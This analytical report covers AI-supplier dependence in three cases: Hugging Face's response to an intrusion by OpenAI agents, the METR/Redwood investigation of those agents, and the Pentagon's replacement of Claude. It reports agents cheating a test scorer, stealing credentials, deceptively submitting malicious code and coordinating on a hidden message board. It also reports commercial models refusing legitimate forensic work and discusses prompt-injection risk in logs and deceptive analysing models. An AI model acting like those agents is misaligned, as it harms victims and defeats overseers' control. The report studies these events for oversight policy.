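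Hugging Face still had to find out what the attacker had read and which credentials it had touched. The company had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, partly from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. At one minute per action, one analyst would need about 293 hours to read them, and a team of ten would need nearly four working days. The work would probably take longer, because the agents had encrypted much of the material and left many misleading traces.

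### The blocked requests

The team first sent the material to commercial models. To analyse an attack, a model has to read the attacker's commands and malicious code, which developers' safeguards are designed to detect. The filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

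An ordinary availability check on the supplier would have found nothing wrong. A responder can find out which parts of a log a model will refuse to analyse only by submitting them.

Anthropic accepts some refusals of this kind as a consequence of caution. Its *Redeploying Fable 5*, which is about a different incident, acknowledges that the safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. A filter that must decide from the text alone will make mistakes, and a developer can choose to make it stricter, so that it stops more attackers but also blocks more defenders. That may well be the right choice for the average customer, but most of the harm falls on customers who are under attack.

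Hugging Face's first disclosure referred to providers in the plural, but the models it later named both came from Anthropic. The case therefore does not prove that a switch to OpenAI would have failed, although people often retell it as though every American model had refused. Better evidence on this point comes from *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. His team asked Anthropic's Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of the team's own open-source project. Both refused. One stopped work early, and the other wanted to switch to a less capable model.

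Rival developers have good reasons to end up with similar filters, because they worry about the same misuse and the US government has pressed them in the same direction. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the June order against two Anthropic models followed reports of a way round Fable's cyber safeguards. The Trump administration also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its own safeguards. A buyer with accounts at three developers may therefore be able to use any of them to write software but none to examine malicious code. This is a common-cause failure, even though all three companies are still operating.

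### GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers

The team switched to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June, about a month earlier. They used a quantised version, which stores each parameter in fewer bits and so needs less memory, but is usually slightly less accurate. With this and other open-weight models, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and deciphered most of the encrypted material.

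Hugging Face published its first account on Thursday 16 July, the same week it detected the intrusion, so the failed attempt with commercial models, the switch and the first analysis took at most about four days in total. Replacing the commercial models took less time than that, because the period also included the analysis. The company's claim that AI saved it days of work is plausible given the size of the log.

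A slower analysis would probably have prolonged the uncertainty more than it prolonged the attack. Hugging Face was already forcing the intruder out when some of the logs became available, and forensic specialists could have worked through the logs by hand. In Shelby's terms, the dependence on AI was degradable even without GLM-5.2. The extra days would still have mattered, because until a company knows which credentials an intruder has touched, it must either replace all of them or leave some at risk.

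Confidentiality also improved, because neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left Hugging Face's systems. Using a commercial model would have meant sending live passwords and keys to another firm during a break-in. If Hugging Face had chosen OpenAI, it would have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it.

Hugging Face could not use GLM-5.2 to find out who was responsible. That information came from OpenAI's systems, where staff began to trace the incident on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to have some stolen credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were dealing with the same incident. By 27 July Hugging Face had concluded that the only customer content accessed was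 five datasets, apparently connected to the test.

### What an open-weight backup costs

GLM-5.2 was a useful backup because, unlike the models it replaced, it was an open-weight model that Hugging Face could run on its own computers. Z.ai could not withdraw that copy, and no company filtered the team's requests. Developers train many open-weight models to decline some requests, but a user can retrain the model or try another. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His description is accurate, though he has an interest in promoting open models because his business is built on them.

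Few companies could have switched as easily as Hugging Face, which works with open-weight models every day and has the hardware and staff to run them. Even so, it had not foreseen the problem, and it now advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. Lee argues that a tested model counts as a fallback but an exception process does not.

The cost of keeping a backup model ready is hard to estimate. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader worried that smaller firms would need a server with eight top-end chips, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough. Both comments are from strangers, and the second may not have taken into account the work of analysing 17,600 encrypted actions. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token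 as Chinese ones when both are bought as online services. That ratio is little help in estimating the cost of a backup that runs for a few days a year, where most of the expense comes from idle hardware, security reviews and keeping staff familiar with the system.

A company could instead rent the model from a cloud firm. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that anyone with servers can host an open-weight model, and that Amazon, Microsoft and several specialists do. Renting means the company doesn't need its own hardware, and it would be much quicker for a small firm. But the company would have to send evidence of the attack to the host, which may have its own rules about malicious code.

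Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were strong models but weaker than the best Anthropic and OpenAI had by July. That was apparently good enough for sorting and decoding a log. Nobody seems to have compared GLM-5.2's reconstruction of the attack with one by a stronger model, so it may have missed something. The gap between GLM-5.2 and stronger models could be larger on a harder task, such as finding an unknown flaw before the attacker does.

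The Manhattan Institute also reports that independent tests found Chinese models far easier than American ones to hijack, meaning that someone else's text can take over the model's behaviour. This matters a good deal in forensic work because the log is full of text that the attacker wrote, which could include instructions for whichever model reads it later. Defenders can reduce the risk by cutting the model off from the network and giving it no power to act. DoorDash, a delivery company that uses Chinese models, told congressional investigators that it treats all inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. The same practice would suit incident responders.

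The feature that helped Hugging Face also helps criminals. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) cites the security vendor ThreatDown, which counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their uploaders advertise as free of guardrails. Users had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and downloading a model doesn't mean using it in an attack, but the figures show that anyone who wants an unrestricted model can easily get one.

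David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that American developers should not restrict tasks that Chinese models readily perform. His argument is persuasive where an equally good open model is available, because a filter then blocks defenders who rely on the commercial service, while attackers can switch to the open model. It is much less persuasive for the strongest models, because attackers cannot download them and their developers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

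### Verified access for defenders

Developers can also relax their filters for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI had introduced a programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added a model that refuses less security work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that by the end of that month OpenAI was also opening the programme to vetted federal, state and local government offices. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, was therefore only partly right when she argued in SecureWorld after the attack that no leading developer offered incident responders verified access with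 relaxed filters.

Anthropic also had a free programme, but its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* described it in July as covering Opus and Sonnet, so verification would not have lifted the blocks on Fable. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the intrusion, when, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged, Hugging Face was already containing the attack and analysing it with open models. Some routes to access existed in July, but a responder needed to have gone through the checks beforehand.

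Both companies have since expanded their offers. In September OpenAI announced $1 billion in credits for cyber defenders (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*). In October Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three. The lowest, Defense Access, explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and both individuals and organisations can apply for it. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, such as penetration testing. Specialised Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each of these organisations together with the US government.

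Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage cyber operations, or 50 trials per tier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

| Access | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The test measures skill at carrying out attacks, and Defense Access is meant for defence, so the 46 blocked trials are not a failure of that tier. They do show that its filter is still strict. Hugging Face's problem was a filter that treated the study of an attack as an attack. How often Defense Access does the same with a real forensic log would matter to the next victim, but the test does not measure this.

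The waiting time is also a problem. Anthropic expects to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days and for Red Team Access within a few weeks. If Hugging Face had applied for Defense Access on the day it detected the intrusion, it might have received an answer at about the time it published its findings. An organisation that can tolerate only a day's interruption would have to apply long before it needs access, and renew that access as models change.

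A victim that uses verified access also loses much of the confidentiality that Hugging Face gained. In July Anthropic's programme required customers to let the company retain their data, and OpenAI's most permissive models could come with limits on accounts that keep no records. The developers have a fair reason, because they can hardly detect someone posing as a defender without seeing what that person does. But the victim would be handing over evidence that may contain working credentials, and its access would still depend on a supplier that could change the terms or be ordered to stop.

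### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report whose recommendations could take this kind of backup away from many American institutions. Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China had spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises their 12 recommendations. These would bar Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, have operators of critical infrastructure remove them from sensitive functions, and prevent federal cybersecurity grants from being used to pay for them.

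Congress has not enacted these proposals, although the government had already barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. If they became law, Hugging Face could probably still use GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack on its own platform, provided that the work was not part of a federal contract, but a federal agency could not. A power company might not be able to either, depending on whether the law treated incident response as a sensitive function and whether it covered a model that stays switched off until an emergency. The downloaded model would still work, and no supplier could withdraw it, but the user's own government could forbid its use, and a contractor that used it could lose its contract.

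The restriction on grants might have less effect than it seems, because the model weights are free. It would mainly apply to paid hosting and commercial products built on Chinese models, which are what a small town or hospital without its own AI staff is most likely to use.

The first security concern is that Chinese developers are subject to Chinese law. The report also warns that more capable models could acquire functions that ordinary security tests would miss. The Manhattan Institute reports that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. A responder might therefore reasonably fear that a model would overlook the traces of a particular intruder. Running the model offline would stop leaks but would not address this risk. Checking a sample of its conclusions by hand, or with an unrelated model, would help more. Neither Hugging Face nor Lee reports any such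 behaviour in GLM-5.2.

Uren finds the report vague about specific dangers and notes that hard-to-detect faults could exist in any AI system, regardless of where it was made. He is right that this argument alone does not single out China. The case for worrying about a model's origin is stronger for a government investigating espionage, where the country that made the model may also be the suspect, than for a company investigating a test that went wrong.

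In July the House Homeland Security Committee said it was examining whether the United States had a strategy to keep companies and cyber defenders from having to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The final report concluded that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. A contractor that obeyed the proposed ban today would have to rely on verified access, a weaker open-weight model or slower manual work.

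To fill the gap, the chairs propose a national open-weight initiative. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, it would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. The Manhattan Institute instead suggests a bargain with the developers, who want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluation of the risks.

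American defenders may need such models even without a ban. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering restricting exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Existing copies of GLM-5.2 would still work, but their owners would be relying on an ageing model while attackers' tools kept improving.

Both American proposals would take time, so a ban that took effect first would remove the backup before its replacement existed. Money also will not remove the risk of misuse. A model that can analyse an attack in hours contains much of the knowledge needed to carry one out, and anyone can use it once it is released. Independent evaluators worried about misuse might therefore insist on weakening the same cyber skills that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face.

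## The outside investigation carried out on OpenAI's premises

Hugging Face could switch the model it used to read its logs, but those logs covered only what the intruding agents did on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI held the records that could explain why the agents attacked and why OpenAI's staff took about a week to notice. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, published their investigation of some of those records, which they had examined at OpenAI's offices.

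### The developer as the only source of evidence

A government that wants to understand an incident inside an AI developer has to rely on that developer for evidence, whereas a company that loses confidence in a forensic firm can usually hire another and give it the same evidence. The developer holds the logs, which include the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. Testing an explanation requires running the developer's models again, and only the developer's staff know how the experiment worked and what is missing from the data.

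Logs of the agents' reasoning helped clarify their motive, which Hugging Face's logs alone could hardly have settled. Early accounts described an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating. Most of them wanted information from Hugging Face about the test's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would reject answers they had not earned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still named the search for solutions as a primary driver, although it also described the agents' preoccupation with the scorer.

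Apollo Research or a government institute could, in principle, have sent investigators in place of METR. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. A buyer would therefore have some choice of investigator, but every investigator would need OpenAI's evidence. If OpenAI had refused to share it, outsiders would have had only Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which could establish what the intruder did but not how its behaviour arose. Anyone who needs to know the cause has to depend on the developer.

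### How the investigation worked

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on 29 July, 16 days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked under contract to METR. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days on site by METR's count.

The investigators began with part of the improvised message board the agents had used to communicate and about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They repeatedly asked for more data, and their understanding of the incident changed as they received it.

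| Visit | Data by the end of the visit | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Too incomplete for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | Transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Slightly over 90 per cent of activity on the main board |

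After the first visit, the team offered to publish using the data it had, provided that the report described the gaps. OpenAI initially preferred this to assembling a complete set. The team then estimated how much was missing by tracing a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample, got a similar result, and collected most of the missing transcripts. According to Greenblatt, the team learned of several central parts of the story only on the third visit, and understood many of them only on the last day of that visit. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have a much less accurate report, and no other supplier could have filled the gaps.

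OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the question about the test.

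The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies.

Some of the excluded questions may be the most important ones for a regulator. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to the same cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to check whether the account was complete or whether a competent company would have stopped the test in June.

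As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. Cybersecurity filters, which had stopped Hugging Face, also interfered with the investigators' analysis. OpenAI made two concessions that a team it had not invited would not have had. It gave the investigators a version of the model without those filters, which METR called crucial, and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

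The publication terms allowed METR to describe the scope and terms of the engagement in general language. OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public, which in principle covered almost everything the team had learned on site. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published report to 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some of them. The terms let METR state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and METR stated that OpenAI had not.

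The investigation's terms were somewhat better than those for METR's routine work two months earlier. METR (2026) noted in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of the text. The investigation's terms were still weaker than Apollo's November agreement, under which OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

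The most serious gap in the evidence was that the team could not run the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that the investigators could read what the model had done without being able to change the instructions and rerun the test to see whether the behaviour stopped. OpenAI describes the model's weights as quarantined, so the experiment is presumably still possible if OpenAI allows it or a law requires it.

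The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It had to request data and rely on OpenAI's description of how staff had selected the data. It spoke in some depth with nine researchers and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. The two reports came out together on 26 August, 28 days after the agreement.

### Using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate its own incident

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in the time available. Many were several million tokens long. If the average was 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need nearly a century to read them all.

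The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

Some of the analysis was poor. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The team had a second Sol agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the action. The investigators checked the most important claims by hand. They also ran twelve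 automated searches over the full set of transcripts, but had no time to make much use of the results of three.

METR wrote that its method could fail if the analysing agents were deceptive. The team noticed no specific lie but was not confident it would have detected one. It also worried that reading about agents helping one another might make Sol more inclined to protect them. Investigators can therefore safely rely on the method only while they have other reasons to believe the model is not trying to mislead them.

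Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, has gone further than METR in saying what may change. He named four circumstances that helped in this case and that probably will not last:

- The agents reasoned in ordinary language, which people could read.
- The activity was large in scale, but smaller than he expects in future incidents.
- The agents were not generally much more capable than humans.
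- The team had no strong reason to think that the model assisting it would sabotage the work.

There was already some room for doubt about sabotage in August, because agents running Sol had knowingly taken part in an attack outside their assigned task. Greenblatt also believes that the difficulty of understanding such incidents is growing faster than the help from better models. If he is right, a report of this quality will become harder to produce even if developers offer the same access.

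Another developer's model would not have had Sol's connection to the incident, but OpenAI would probably have objected to sending 1,300 confidential transcripts to a competitor, since it restricted even short quotations. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face. It might well be weaker than Sol, but it could reread a sample of the transcripts, and the investigators could then check those where the two models' readings differed. Both models could still miss the same things, so this would reduce the dependence on Sol but not remove it.

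### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argue that nobody in another industry would call this arrangement independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the evidence and could redact the results. It would also decide whether to invite the same investigators next time.

METR's own report gives the critics some support. In it, METR acknowledges that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions and deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been more critical if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

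The usual justification for such limits is protecting trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, thinks AI companies could give outsiders access. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that OpenAI did not have to let anyone in. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called the access voluntary and noted that OpenAI was not required to make so much detail public. The company also gave more than it had first promised. METR reported that OpenAI's staff answered questions openly during a very busy period, and it called the exercise an excellent precedent. A developer that was only criticized for such openness might reasonably publish its own report next time without inviting outside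 investigators.

This is a fair defence of OpenAI's conduct, but it does not make the report more independent. The published findings are hardly flattering to OpenAI, and METR sets out the gaps in its data with unusual care, so its answers to the seven agreed questions deserve a good deal of trust. The investigation offers no assurance on the questions that OpenAI excluded. OpenAI's statement that METR and Redwood conducted an "independent investigation" is therefore misleading unless readers also know how narrow it was. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact prompt. The outside report partly filled that gap, because METR described what the agents' instructions required.

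### The access that finding a cause would require

METR had published its view of a proper investigation in July, just before its visits began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and interview staff. They would need either complete transcripts or the original test environments. They would also search the training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents had occurred during training.

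The most demanding proposal is ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Such a test could show that a particular kind of training caused the misconduct, whereas transcripts can show only that the two occurred together. It would also use the developer's computers and staff, possibly for a long time. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower investigations early on to establish basic facts.

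The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate air crashes and other transport accidents without an invitation. Federal law allows its investigators to enter an accident site, test the aircraft and its parts, and inspect related records, processes and facilities. The board can also subpoena evidence and testimony, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

| What the investigator needs | METR and Redwood in August 2026 | The NTSB after an air crash |
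|---|---|---|
| The system that failed | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model | Can examine and test the aircraft |
| Records | Received what OpenAI agreed to provide | Can inspect records and subpoena them |
| Witnesses | Spoke with nine researchers | Can compel testimony |
| Scope | Needed OpenAI's agreement | Decides for itself |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Publishes its own findings, with legal limits on disclosing trade secrets |

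The NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates. It usually admits the manufacturer and the airline as parties to an investigation because their engineers know the aircraft best. Those engineers help establish the facts under the board's direction, but the board alone does the analysis and determines the probable cause. A similar body for AI would still need OpenAI's researchers to explain their systems. But it could insist on an answer, and it could criticise the company without risking its access to the next incident.

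American law also bars the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute the wording. A similar rule would address METR's worry about discouraging openness better than gentle wording does. The drawback is that victims must prove their case by other means.

Compulsory powers would not make an investigation quick. The NTSB, which has such powers, often takes one to two years to publish a final report, whereas METR and Redwood took four weeks. A ministry deciding whether to keep using a model after an incident probably cannot wait a year, so it would want a narrow early report as well as a full one later. An AI investigation board would also have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the evaluators.

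Authorities already learn of some incidents through mandatory reports, but the developer writes those reports. European Union rules require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). In September the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about another incident, in which agents had hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived.

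The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents and itself evaluate a general-purpose model, with access to source code if necessary. These powers are much closer to the NTSB's. But the Act's definition of such models excludes those in research and development before they reach the market, so the powers may not cover the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Individual members cannot compel a reply, although a congressional committee can issue a subpoena.

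### The dismissal of three safety researchers

An investigator without subpoena power depends on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

Either way, the next investigator may find it harder to get candid answers. A researcher who is unsure what contact is permitted has a strong reason to say less, or to ask a manager first. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, as would protection from dismissal for staff who follow them. A subpoena also protects a willing witness, who can say that the law required an answer. METR could not offer that protection to the nine researchers it interviewed.

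## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

The US Defense Department used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort intelligence, write software and help plan operations. These are general military uses, not AI safety services, but the case is included because it is a well-documented example of a government replacing its only supplier of an advanced AI model. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, and it had a large budget and several companies competing to take over, whereas Hugging Face had no warning before commercial models refused its requests.

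### How Claude became the only model on classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of two lawsuits over the dispute. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

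Much of the classified use went through the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform run by the data company Palantir. According to a BBC report of 5 October, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons.

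The Pentagon already had a second supplier for unclassified work. Its in-house AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2026).

### The dispute over two excluded uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. These limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor enforce the limits technically.

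Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says the Pentagon's alarm began in January. After American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the company might cut off access. In an interview reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), he recalled telling Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military might depend on one software provider "without another alternative".

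In mid-February a senior Pentagon official predicted that disentangling the department from Claude would be very painful, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms and said he had many other vendors to choose from. He also threatened to obtain Claude without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires. That threat suggests the department had no ready substitute.

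Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, so the military was starting to replace its main AI model in the first week of a war.

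### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no hearing beforehand. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo, finished after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements.

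The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks was manipulation under the statute, whatever Anthropic's motive.

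The difference in wording explains only part of the conflict. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the Washington majority rejected the retaliation claim, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* summary. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

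Neither court required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin's March order expressly allowed it to switch suppliers by lawful means, so the migration could continue whoever won. The litigation mattered more to contractors, who, according to MeriTalk, had to certify that they no longer used Anthropic's technology. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude still face legal risk unless Anthropic wins. A government that leaves an AI supplier therefore also has to find out which of its contractors depend on it.

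### The arrival of the rivals

When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it had one possible replacement. Elon Musk's xAI had become the second company approved for classified settings that same week, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that day that he shared Anthropic's red lines. After a backlash from staff and the public, OpenAI added limits on surveillance to the agreement. OpenAI, the most obvious substitute, might therefore have refused for the same reason as Anthropic.

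On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. These networks handle information up to the secret level (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Some of the seven mainly sell cloud computing or chips, so the number with a model that could do Claude's work was probably nearer three or four. That was still a great improvement on having one supplier.

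*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes a Pentagon trial of rival models with 25 "power users", people who already relied heavily on AI, across five military commands around the world. The trial began at the start of March on a platform separate from Maven. The models gave different answers to the same prompts, and testers got better results when they adapted the prompts to each model. A senior official, who gave no scores or rankings, said that some users had expected to prefer Anthropic but had resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon feared.

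At the end of August the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's model, to GenAI.mil. This gave the platform's 1.7 million users more choice but did little to help the classified work that had depended on Claude.

### What took the time

Installing a different model took minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to Palantir called it simple. Clearance, integration, and getting staff to trust and understand the new model took longer.

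The Pentagon's evaluators and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before it enters operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. A rival has to pass similar reviews. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

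The Pentagon finished replacing Claude in a little over seven months. One likely reason is that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and xAI already held defence contracts before the break, and xAI was already approved for classified settings. The Pentagon may also have hurried its reviews, although the officials who described the migration did not say so. Anthropic's own vetting took 18 months, which suggests how long the process would have taken for a company with no clearance.

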